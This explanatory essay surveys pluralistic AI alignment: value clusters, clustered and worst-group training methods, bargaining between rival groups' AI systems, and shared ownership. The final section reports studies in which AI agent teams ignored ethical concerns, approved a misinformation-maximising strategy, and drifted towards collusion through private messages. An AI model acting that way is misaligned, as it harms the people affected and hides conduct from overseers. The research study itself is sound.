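Groups that can't agree on common principles might not need to if each can have AI systems aligned with its own values. Varshney and colleagues, for example, imagine a counselling AI with one version for the United States and another for China. A set of people who have similar preferences and share one alignment target is called a cluster. Clusters would make disagreement much easier to handle, provided that people's values fall into groups and developers can identify them.

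### Whether values fall into groups

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, found clusters of countries by asking people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can either kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Visitors to a website made nearly 40 million such choices. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues measured the strength of nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. A program then merged countries with similar scores into groups, and small groups into larger ones. This produced three clusters:

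- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young is much weaker than that of the other two.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It has an especially strong preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

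The clusters match an existing map of world cultures fairly well, and they also appeared among people who saw only pictures of the dilemmas, so language doesn't explain them. But the clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences, not in direction. Worldwide, people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Among the roughly 490,000 people who answered questions about themselves, no difference in age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

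These clusters are also based on national averages, drawn from people who chose to take part. Two neighbouring countries can have different averages even if most of their citizens' values overlap. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared individuals' values using three sets of surveys, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries. It found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only values about conformity seemed to be shared within countries and to differ between them.

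Later data are similar. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language group explained between 7 and 17 percent of the variation in personal values, not significantly more than a single personality trait did. To see how little that is, suppose two groups are the same size and membership explains 10 percent of the variation in some value. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the lower-scoring group will still score above a random member of the higher-scoring group about 32 percent of the time.

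A developer who gave every country its own AI would therefore misjudge what many people want. It makes more sense to group people by their preferences, wherever they live.

### How clustered training works

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes PREC, a system for robots such as exoskeletons, which help people walk. PREC looks for a few versions of the control software that together suit everyone reasonably well. It keeps the number small because each version has to be tested. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could test three versions, but not a separate one for every patient.

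Each user watches short clips of movement and rates each one good or bad. The system then works as follows:

1. It studies the clips from all users without their ratings, and learns to predict how each action will change the robot's state. This gives it a common description of movement.
2. It guesses each user's cluster. The developer has decided how many clusters there are, and each has its own reward model. The system assigns a user to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that user's ratings.
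3. It refits each cluster's reward model to the ratings of the users it has just assigned there.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, moving users whose ratings now fit another cluster better.
5. When the clusters have settled, it trains one policy for each. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions.

Suppose Ana has rated three clips. The first cluster's reward model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to the ratings she gave, which multiply to 0.504. The second cluster's model assigns them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.12. If both clusters were equally likely to begin with, the probability that Ana belongs to the first is 0.504 ÷ (0.504 + 0.12), or about 81 percent, so the system assigns her to that cluster.

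Refitting to a cluster with only two or three members could treat their rating mistakes as preferences. To prevent this, the refitting step also gives a small weight to everyone else's ratings. Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the steps never makes the overall fit worse, and that the fit levels off. However, it may level off before the steps find the best possible grouping.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users. The users differed in how much they cared about three qualities, such as saving energy, a stable posture and a regular gait. PREC grouped the users only slightly better than the best rival method with two clusters, but much better with five, scoring 0.54 against 0.27 on a standard measure of how cleanly the clusters separate.

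With three or five clusters, PREC satisfied users more than a single shared policy did, both on average and among the worst-off 30 percent. It also did better than giving each user an individual policy, because each user had rated only 50 or 100 clips, too few to learn one person's tastes reliably. The results largely held when Kim and colleagues corrupted 28 percent of the ratings.

The test favored clustering, though, because the simulated users had simple, fixed preferences. The evidence from real people is weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split into two clusters 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model correctly predicted people's preferred summary 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The two clusters' own models were correct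 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time.

It isn't clear that those two clusters were real. Shashidhar and colleagues represented each person's taste by a list of numbers and looked for people with similar lists. When the lists had eight numbers, the most similar pair they mention scored 0.80 out of a possible 1. But 21 people make 210 pairs, and if all the lists were random, about one pair would score that high. When the lists had 16 numbers, they mention different pairs as similar.

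Research on personalisation in general is also mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that ordinary training often matches or beats personalised methods. Kang also proves that disagreement, which ordinary preference training treats as noise, makes it possible to learn many people's preferences efficiently from shared data, provided their tastes differ in enough ways to reveal every quality that could change which answer is best for someone. A simple learner then makes only a limited amount of error in total, however long it runs, but if tastes don't differ enough, the total keeps growing for every learner in a broad class.

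### One policy that protects the worst-off group

Developers can respect several groups without building a separate system for each. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to train a single policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The paper first proves that a policy trained on one reward model must fall short of the best each group could have had. The minimum shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and smaller for groups that make up more of the population. With just two groups, of 90 and 10 percent of the population, the minimum is nine times as large for the smaller group.

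They illustrated this with film reviews. Most of the people giving feedback wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and hardly cared how positive they were. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The MaxMin method learns a reward model for each group, by guessing and refitting much as PREC does, and then trains one policy to raise the lowest group score.

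This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short. On the island from the earlier sections, 100 people split 40, 35 and 25 over plans X, Y and Z, and no plan pleases everyone. There, the method would amount to the worst-off rule, whose lottery gives each person an expected utility of about 0.49.

The method also has to compare scores between groups. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but make that group look much better off, so the policy might stop helping it. Somebody must decide what score counts as zero for each group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes mixing policies after training, lists MaxMin-RLHF among methods with notable practical limitations.

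### A set of models that mirrors the population

Another approach uses several reward models without assigning each person to one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of reward models that disagree as often as people do, a property called pairwise calibration. If 65 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y, then reward models holding 65 percent of the total weight should score X higher than Y.

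On the island, three reward models could achieve exact calibration. Each would rank the plans as one group does and be weighted by that group's share of the islanders, 40, 35 or 25 percent. A single reward model can't come close, because in every pair it has to put one plan ahead 100 percent of the time. Its best ranking is X, then Y, then Z, which is wrong about the 35 percent who prefer Y to X, the 25 percent who prefer Z to Y and the 60 percent who prefer Z to X. Halpern and colleagues measure calibration by the average squared error, which is 0.18 here.

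They prove that the number of models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of people. Halving the error takes at most about twice as many models. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard even for one prompt, so in practice they add one model at a time, training each to correct what the earlier ones got wrong. A developer can then show users several answers, let them pick the model they like, or choose a model at random for each request.

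Because the method does not track who gave which answer, its models may not correspond to real groups. Suppose half of people prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The people who prefer A might all prefer C, or they might all prefer D. The percentages are the same either way, so a perfectly calibrated set of models could contain points of view that no actual person holds. This matters little if the aim is to offer a range of answers, but it matters more if someone claims that each model represents a community.

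### Personalised training

Ordinary training can also neglect a group because its members are harder to please. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, a model writes a batch of answers, and training reinforces those that score above the batch's average. Suppose answers for one group usually score 0.3, answers for another usually score 0.8, and the batch averages 0.55. An answer for the first group that scores 0.5 is excellent by that group's standards, but training will discourage it because it is below the batch's average.

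*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by comparing each answer with the past scores of the user's own cluster. Its method, P-GRPO, subtracts the cluster's average from the answer's score and divides the result by the cluster's spread. If the spread is 0.1 in both groups, the answer that scores 0.5 gets −3 for the first group and +2 for the second.

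They tested P-GRPO on the records of about 6,000 film viewers, where the model had to pick which film a user watched next.

| Method | Correct choices | Gap between best-served and worst-served cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 0.125 |
| GRPO with separate averages for each cluster in a batch | 73.7% | 0.112 |
| VPL, which infers a hidden taste profile for each user | 75.3% | 0.232 |
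| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 0.113 |

VPL and P-GRPO were about equally accurate, but VPL's gap between groups was twice as large, so personalisation can raise the average while leaving some groups far behind. P-GRPO avoided that, but its gap was barely smaller than that of ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues assigned viewers to clusters at random, the benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that the groups in this data were real. But these groups differed in their taste in films, so the results don't show that the method works when people disagree about what is right.

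### Guarantees for overlapping groups

The methods described so far assign each person to one cluster, but a woman may be a nurse, a mother, a Catholic and a night-shift worker. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method that protects many overlapping groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of memberships would be impractical, because six groups can produce up to 64 combinations and 20 groups over a million.

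Their method keeps a lottery over possible answers for each group on a list. It gives the nurse a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries. Whenever she compares two answers, it updates those lotteries and their weights. With enough data, no single lottery for a whole group would beat what its members already receive, judged by the average of their own comparisons.

This gives each listed group the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues had found for the whole population. The guarantee is much stronger when members of a group agree. If they all have the same favourite answer, and the model is allowed to give it without restriction, the loss shrinks to zero.

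In the coffee experiment, worst-group distortion fell from 1.28 with Nash learning to 1.08, so the worst-served group got about 93 percent of what the best single lottery could have given it. In principle, a group could do better than that lottery, because its members can receive different coffees depending on which other groups they belong to.

The protection covers only groups that someone thought to list, and Brodkey and colleagues chose theirs by judgment after looking at a sample set aside for the purpose. Adding groups to the list takes few extra comparisons, but protecting a group with 1 percent of the population takes about ten times as many as protecting one with 10 percent.

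### What two clusters gain on the island

The island example shows how much there is to gain when the AI can give different people different plans. The table shows the best plan for each cluster under every possible way of grouping the 40, the 35 and the 25.

| Clusters | Plans | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | Z | 56.5 |
| The 40 with the 35; the 25 alone | Y; Z | 68 |
| The 40 with the 25; the 35 alone | X; Y | 80 |
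| The 40 alone; the 35 with the 25 | X; Z | 96.5 |
| Three separate clusters | X; Y; Z | 100 |

The best split into two clusters gives the 40 their favourite plan, for a total of 40 points. The other 60 get Z, which is worth 0.9 to each of the 35 and 1 to each of the 25, for a total of 56.5. This is a Pareto improvement over giving everyone Z, because the 40 gain a point each and nobody loses. A third cluster would add only 3.5 points, which might not justify building and testing another system.

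Grouping the wrong people together wastes much of the benefit, and grouping people at random would waste all of it. If a coin toss assigned people to clusters, each cluster would have the same mix of people as the whole island, so Z would be best for both. This happened to the film viewers in Wang and colleagues' study.

All of these gains depend on being able to decide separately for each group. If the plans are ways for a household assistant to behave, the 40 can have X at home while their neighbours have Z. But if X builds a harbour in the only bay and Z keeps the bay wild, two AI systems can't deliver both, and the most anyone can achieve is still 56.5. Training each system to pursue a different plan would just put the systems in the same conflict as the islanders.

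### Disagreement inside a cluster

Even when decisions are separable, each cluster still needs an aggregation rule, because its members can disagree. In the cluster of 60, the 35 slightly prefer Y to Z. If the cluster holds a majority vote, Y wins by 35 to 25. The 35 gain 0.1 each, the other 25 drop from 1 to 0, and the island's total falls from 96.5 to 75.

The training method can make the same difference. Nash learning without a drift penalty would select Y for the cluster, because Y beats each of the other plans in a majority vote. A reward model would favour Z, because everyone in the cluster prefers Z to X. This lets Z win about 71 percent of its comparisons, compared with 58 percent for Y. Here the reward model does better, but only because annotators' comparisons included X. If they compared only Y and Z, the reward model would favour Y too.

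Dissenters may be worse off in a cluster than in the general population. Suppose a developer groups 1,000 strict believers together and gives them an AI tutor that teaches girls to expect an early marriage, but 50 of the girls want to become engineers. Many people in a country of a million might support them, but within the cluster they are outnumbered 19 to 1, and the tutor is fully aligned with the cluster's values.

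More clusters would help only if the system could recognise the girls as different. It learns from what people tell it, and a girl who shares a device with her parents may not rate answers honestly. A right to leave a cluster would therefore probably protect dissenters better than more accurate clustering, although leaving is hard for a child.

### Who belongs where, and who decides

People also don't fit into one cluster for every purpose. Halpern and colleagues object to fixed groups because preferences depend heavily on context, and because annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A man might agree with his church about marriage, with his trade union about wages and with neither about vaccines. A system that clusters him by his views on marriage will get his views on wages and vaccines wrong. He might also change his mind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge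 that their method assumes stable groups, and that it may serve people on the boundary between clusters less well.

A developer could form separate clusters for each subject, but would then have fewer ratings to learn from in each. Adding clusters involves the same trade-off. In the film experiment, accuracy rose as the clusters became finer, and the gap between groups was smallest at about 20 clusters. With very many clusters, performance fell because each had too little data.

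Statistics can help choose the number of groups, but they can't determine how different two groups must be before they deserve separate systems. PREC leaves this decision to the deployer, who may have to consider regulation and cost as well as users' wishes. The Moral Machine's three clusters put Japan with Saudi Arabia, and France with Latin America. These clusters may fairly summarize how people answered questions about unavoidable car crashes, but few citizens of those countries would accept them as a reason to be given AI with the same moral outlook.

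Assigning people to clusters can also expose private information about them. A label that improves somebody's film recommendations could reveal their sexuality or religion, which is dangerous in countries where the state punishes people for either. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group they are in, change it and opt out of personalisation. They also suggest methods that don't require a company to store everyone's preferences in one place. These seem like minimum requirements for any system that handles moral or political questions. Letting people choose their own cluster would go further, though some would choose the group they want to be seen in rather than the one that suits them.

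### Entrenched division

Separate systems could make groups more distinct. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the number of models small, because extreme personalisation might reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Wang and colleagues also warn that users may see fewer perspectives and society may lose a shared body of information.

This could happen even if no group became more extreme. Suppose two clusters average 4 and 6 on some political question, and people typically differ from their own cluster's average by 2 points, so the clusters overlap a lot. Now suppose that talking to their cluster's AI moves each person a tenth of the way towards the cluster's average every year. After ten years, the averages are still 4 and 6, but people typically differ from their own cluster's average by only 0.7 points, and the overlap has largely disappeared. A developer who measured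 the clusters again would find them much more distinct, and might conclude that the original grouping had been right.

None of the experiments described here followed real users for long enough to show whether this happens. A single system for everyone could also change people by pulling them towards one set of views, and some groups would rightly object. The risk of division is therefore more a reason to limit what clusters apply to than a reason to avoid them altogether. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a model's behaviour the same for everyone when it gives factual information or when safety is at stake. For example, a Hindu and a Muslim could each have a tutor who respects their religion, and both tutors could give the same account of last week's election.

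### A cluster united by malice

Clustering works best when a group's members agree with one another and differ from everybody else, which is also true of a group that shares a hatred. Suppose 5 people out of 100 want an AI that helps them torment their neighbours. The other 95 would outvote them in a single system, but if the 5 had their own cluster, they would be unanimous and clustered training would give them the AI they want.

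Several of the alternatives also fail here. If nothing except their neighbours' misery would satisfy the 5, they would always be the worst-off group, so a policy that protects the worst-off would shift towards what they want. The guarantee for overlapping groups would cover them if anyone put them on the list of groups.

Halpern and colleagues show that if a set of reward models is already accurate, a developer can remove extreme outliers without losing much calibration. But a model counts as an outlier when it disagrees with the population unusually often. This test could exclude a model with unusual but harmless preferences and keep one that agreed with most people about nearly everything but rewarded cruelty to one small minority.

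The wish to torment somebody is not a separable preference, because satisfying it affects the victim. A developer could therefore let each group control only what happens to its own members, and apply the same protections against harm to every system. That would prevent the torment, but giving each group its own AI doesn't determine what the shared protections should be.

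## When rival groups' AI systems share a world

If each group on the island has its own AI, nobody has to choose an aggregation rule. But the systems still have to settle shared decisions, such as whether to build a harbour in the bay, and they can do so only by trading, bargaining, threatening or fighting. Separate alignment therefore moves these conflicts from inside one system to between several. One advantage is that the groups don't have to agree on an alignment target before anyone builds an AI. The risk is that rival systems may fail to reach a decision and wreck the bay in a fight, whereas an aggregation rule nearly always produces some decision.

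### Harm to outsiders

Korinek and Balwit trace the gap between direct alignment (with the operator) and social alignment (with everyone affected) to what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. An AI that watches people without their consent imposes an externality on them, and so does one that replaces workers and lowers wages across the economy. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits far more people than its developer. Korinek and Balwit want systems to give harms and benefits to outsiders their proper weight, not to reduce every harm to zero.

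Who counts as an outsider depends on the group being considered. Suppose two corporations have competing AI systems, and each gains customers at the other's expense. Each system serves its own company's workers, shareholders and suppliers. The country may accept the losses the companies inflict on each other because competition benefits consumers. Korinek and Balwit's examples of goals that nearly everyone in the world shares include avoiding human extinction and making sure that people can still live if AI replaces all human labour.

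They propose several remedies:

- Impact assessments, like those for new roads and pipelines, would identify harms that operators don't know about or would rather not look for.
- Informal norms would let employees and customers put pressure on companies.
- Laws could ban the worst uses, set minimum standards and let victims sue.
- Taxes would suit activities that do some good but too much harm, such as tracking people, and the revenue could go to those affected.
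- Some rules would apply to AI systems directly as well as to their operators. For example, regulators can check a lending algorithm for bias more easily than they can check the decisions of many separate loan officers.

These remedies work best when the groups live under one government that can make an operator pay. Countries usually have no such authority above them, and a government whose AI harms foreigners has little reason to tax itself. The groups then need a deal that each prefers to a fight.

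### Why rivals can usually find a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains that such deals should normally exist because war destroys lives and resources, so both sides would be better off agreeing to its likely result without fighting. He then asks what stops them from doing so.

Suppose two groups want a resource worth 1. Each would win a fight with probability 1/2, and fighting would destroy 20 percent of the resource. The winner would get 0.8, so each group expects 0.4 from a fight. Each will therefore accept any peaceful split that gives it more than 0.4. Both prefer a split to fighting when the first group's share is between 0.4 and 0.6.

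The groups don't need to share any values to reach a deal. One might want the land for a monastery and the other for a casino. They also don't need equal strength. If the first group would win 70 percent of the time, it expects 0.56 from a fight and the second expects 0.24, so both would still prefer a deal that gives the first group between 0.56 and 0.76. However, the weaker group gets less only because it is weaker.

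Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of winning, that neither side likes to gamble for its own sake, and that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. If they dislike risk, the range of settlements both prefer to fighting is wider. He makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting.

### What malice does to the range

Malice can remove the range even if no group enjoys fighting itself. Suppose each group values an outcome at its own share minus m times its rival's share. A group with an m of 0 doesn't care what its rival gets, while a group with an m of 1 would give up one unit of its own share to destroy one unit of its rival's.

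A fight is now worth 0.4 − 0.4m to each group. If the first group gets a share x in a deal, the second gets 1 − x, so the deal is worth x − m(1 − x) to the first group. The first group prefers the deal if x is more than (0.4 + 0.6m) ÷ (1 + m). By the same calculation, the second group prefers it if x is less than (0.6 + 0.4m) ÷ (1 + m).

| m | Shares for the first group that both prefer to fighting | Width of the range |
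|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 1 or more | None | 0 |

At m = 1, each group cares only about the difference between the two shares, so any deal that one prefers to a fight is worse than a fight for the other. Groups with incompatible goals therefore have room for a deal unless their mutual malice is strong.

Making war more destructive wouldn't help either. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the resource, the width of the range is d × (1 − m) ÷ (1 + m). When m is below 1, a larger d gives both sides more to gain from peace. When m is 2, deterrence fails because each group would rather see the whole resource destroyed than split it evenly. An even split is worth −0.5 to each group, a fight is worth −0.4, and destroying the whole resource is worth 0.

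When only one group is malicious, the two can still reach a deal, but the malice improves that group's terms. If the groups have different values of m, there is a range of deals both would accept whenever the product of the two values is less than 1. Suppose the first group has m = 4 and the second has no malice. The first group refuses any share below 0.56, so the second can get at most 0.44, compared with up to 0.6 from a rival without malice. People who wanted a hell for others gained a similar advantage in the parliament described earlier.

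An AI that is perfectly aligned with a hateful group will negotiate with the group's m. If both sides have m = 1, no split exists that both prefer, so greater intelligence won't help their systems find one. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities), Clifton considers such extreme cases unlikely and is more concerned that milder spite shrinks the range and makes other obstacles to a deal more dangerous.

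AI systems might also become spiteful even when their principals are not. Developers sometimes select agents by how well they do relative to their opponents, and Clifton notes that this can reward an agent for accepting a loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. If the agent's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, then m = 1. Developers can avoid this by changing the training, which is much easier than removing hatred from a human group.

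### Hidden strength

Even without malice, two groups can miss deals that would leave both better off than fighting. If each side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each expects a fight to yield 0.72 of what is at stake, and no split can satisfy both. They can't both be right, and comparing what they know could correct the error. But Fearon points out that each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

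Suppose the first group makes a final offer without knowing how strong the second is. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the second group is weak and would win a fight a quarter of the time, and a 20 percent chance that the two groups are equally strong. A weak rival will accept 0.2, but a strong one needs 0.4.

If the first group offers 0.4, it is certain of peace and keeps 0.6. If it offers just over 0.2, a weak rival accepts and a strong rival fights. The first group then expects about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.72, so it makes the low offer and accepts a 20 percent chance of war. A strong rival can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

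A state could prove its strength by revealing its weapons, but that might help the other side counter them. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had contempt for the Japanese army, and a historian Fearon cites suggests that deliberate Japanese secrecy may have been the reason.

Clifton suggests that AI negotiators could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and pass back only the facts needed for a bargain, such as each side's chance of winning a conflict. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies agents that reveal private information on certain conditions, which might include the other side committing not to exploit what it learns. If agents can make such disclosures and commitments, an outcome without wasteful conflict is always available, though they may not reach it.

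Each side would also have to be sure that the copy it inspected was genuine. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that wars between people and AI systems are especially prone to failures of information, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two human groups would face the same difficulties in judging each other's AI.

### Promises that cannot be enforced

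Suppose the two groups are equally strong today, but next year the second will have a better AI and would win 90 percent of fights. The first would then expect only 0.08 from a fight, so the second could force it to accept little more than that. If the first group attacks now, it can expect 0.4. The second group would promise it 0.45 forever to avoid a war today, but the first group knows that the second will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

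*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to pre-emptive war and considers commitment problems of this kind the more important cause. Sudden advances in AI would make these problems worse, because a small lead could soon become a decisive one.

Capable AI systems might be able to make promises that people can't. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Neither side could then break the treaty merely by changing its mind. But AI may become able to start a destructive war before it can build or inspect such a successor, and a group that pauses to make its system more trustworthy may fall behind.

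Binding promises also create a danger. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of Alice, who has committed to demanding 50 percent of a resource, and Bob, who has committed to demanding 70 percent. If neither allowed for exceptions, they will fight, even though both could have accepted a different split. They might avoid this by making conditional commitments, such as agreeing to use another procedure if their demands conflict. Clifton adds that more credible commitments could lead to more threats, so a partial improvement might increase total harm.

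One proposal for limiting that harm is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it takes a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against its owner. Someone who wanted money could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. This depends on the threatener wanting only a concession, since a malicious one would still prefer to threaten the owner.

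### Goods that cannot be divided

If the resource is a holy site that only one group can control, the loser gets 0 and would rather fight for an expected 0.4. A coin toss gives each group an expected 0.5, so both prefer it to a fight. But the loser of the toss is back at 0 and again has a reason to fight, so the groups need a way to bind themselves to the result. This is another commitment problem, and the AI systems that could keep a treaty could also abide by the result of a coin toss.

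Fearon doubts that indivisible goods cause many wars. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He admits that some of these solutions are politically impossible. For example, the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody considered having the candidates alternate.

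An AI negotiator could search through far more combinations of payments, dates and exchanges than a diplomat could. That would help where people hadn't thought of a good arrangement, but it would help less where they consider any payment for a holy site an insult. Leibo and colleagues note that many cultures place sacred values above survival. An AI aligned with such a group would misrepresent it by treating the site as worth 1 and accepting 0.5 in cash.

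### One AI with two owners

The groups could own one system together, which would avoid bargaining between separate systems. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present this as an alternative to an arms race, in which each country would have less time to make its AI safe. They show that it matters a great deal whether the owners have the same beliefs.

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will divide it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal split.

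Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities can't produce this policy if the weights are fixed. With equal weights, for example, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Critch and Russell prove that the weights must change for a policy to be efficient, meaning that neither owner could expect to do better under another policy without the other expecting to do worse. At each step, the system multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner originally assigned to everything the system has observed so far. It also uses each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner.

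If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot now gives Alice's interests nine times the weight of Bob's and hands her the cake.

Smaller differences add up over time. Suppose two countries agree to share an AI and start with equal weight. One gives each new event a probability of 0.6, and the other gives it 0.4. After ten such events, the first country has about 58 times the weight of the second, which gives the better forecaster near-total control.

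Sharing an AI doesn't remove the commitment problem, because the losing country may well regret the deal. It accepted the changing weights because it expected to gain from them, and it now has an AI that gives its interests almost no weight. Some of its citizens may not have been born when it agreed. Critch and Russell mention this risk only briefly, saying that such contracts could help negotiations "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract". Their model leaves out anything the owners might do after they create the system, such as seizing it or building another.

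The bet is also less attractive than it looks, because Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. One of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while an equal split would have given them a combined 40. The duellists in the earlier example made the same kind of agreement. Critch and Russell assume that the owners have already heard each other's views and still disagree. It would make sense for real countries to compare evidence first and guarantee each side a minimum share. Each would have to give up some of what it expects to win, but the loser would have less reason to break the deal.

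Joint ownership doesn't solve the problem of malice either. If both owners have the same m and equal weights, the sum of their utilities is proportional to (1 − m) times the total they receive. When m is above 1, a system that maximises this sum will destroy the whole resource.

### Coexistence under local norms

Leibo and colleagues think people have never relied on shared values to keep the peace. Drivers with different destinations follow the same traffic rules, and legislators who disagree about nearly everything follow the same procedures. Someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because they respect the court, fear the police, benefit from the system in other ways or are used to it. Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

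They propose four principles for designing AI:

- Contextual grounding: the system knows where it is, whom it is dealing with and what they expect. A joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.
- Community customization: each community shapes the norms of the AI it uses, within limits that the wider society sets.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
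- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over part of the system's behaviour, so no single body decides everything.

The company that makes the underlying model would keep some basic safety limits, and others would adapt the model to their communities. Leibo and colleagues expect groups to seek power whatever their AI is like, so they want institutions that prevent any one group from gaining enough power to dominate the others.

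This fits the bargaining model well. Two groups with incompatible goals don't need to converge if courts and customs can help them find a split between 0.4 and 0.6 and make them keep to it. But local norms can't settle a conflict between localities. Leibo and colleagues discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker's community and the couple's have conflicting norms about this. A court can decide the case only by applying some rule to both.

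The same difficulty is clearer in one of their own examples. They use the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation against local resistance to illustrate how coercion can hold a society together. But in the segregated districts, the local norm was itself the injustice. The federal government imposed a principle on one community rather than just managing a disagreement between communities. An AI that follows local norms needs some such principle to recognise which norms to refuse.

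Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, whose stitching can be strong or weak whatever the pattern, and say that researchers can rigorously study methods of managing conflict. This reply shows that they have some standards, but it doesn't settle whether a peaceful arrangement is just, because a society can be stable while a majority oppresses a minority too weak to resist.

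They also consider the objection that a powerful AI might manipulate or ignore the approval and disapproval meant to guide it. They propose designing decentralised feedback that gets stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. This is a good aim, but they don't explain how to achieve it. If one group's AI became much stronger than all the others, the separate authorities might be unable to restrain it. Their approach is most convincing for a world where power remains divided, and developers would have to help keep it divided.

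### Evidence from groups of AI systems

Coexistence also depends on whether systems that behave well alone still do so in groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, AI consultants advised a client, such as a bank seeking to make its loans more profitable. In the other two, AI programmers built software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The same model did each task both alone and as a team of agents with different roles.

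Teams of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but that wasn't the main reason for the ethics gap. When Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, single agents' consulting proposals still scored 2.27 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

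The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software project, an agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

Better models can narrow the gap. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it didn't shrink in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, partly because one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. These models are all about a year old or older, so the results are better evidence that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a team than of how often this happens with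 current systems.

Großmann concludes more generally that alignment does not compose, and cites other studies from 2026. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform pushed a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would have taken by default. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared objective and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, though talk of collusion didn't always lead to action. Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decisions just by changing the order in which its agents interacted. As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned initially.

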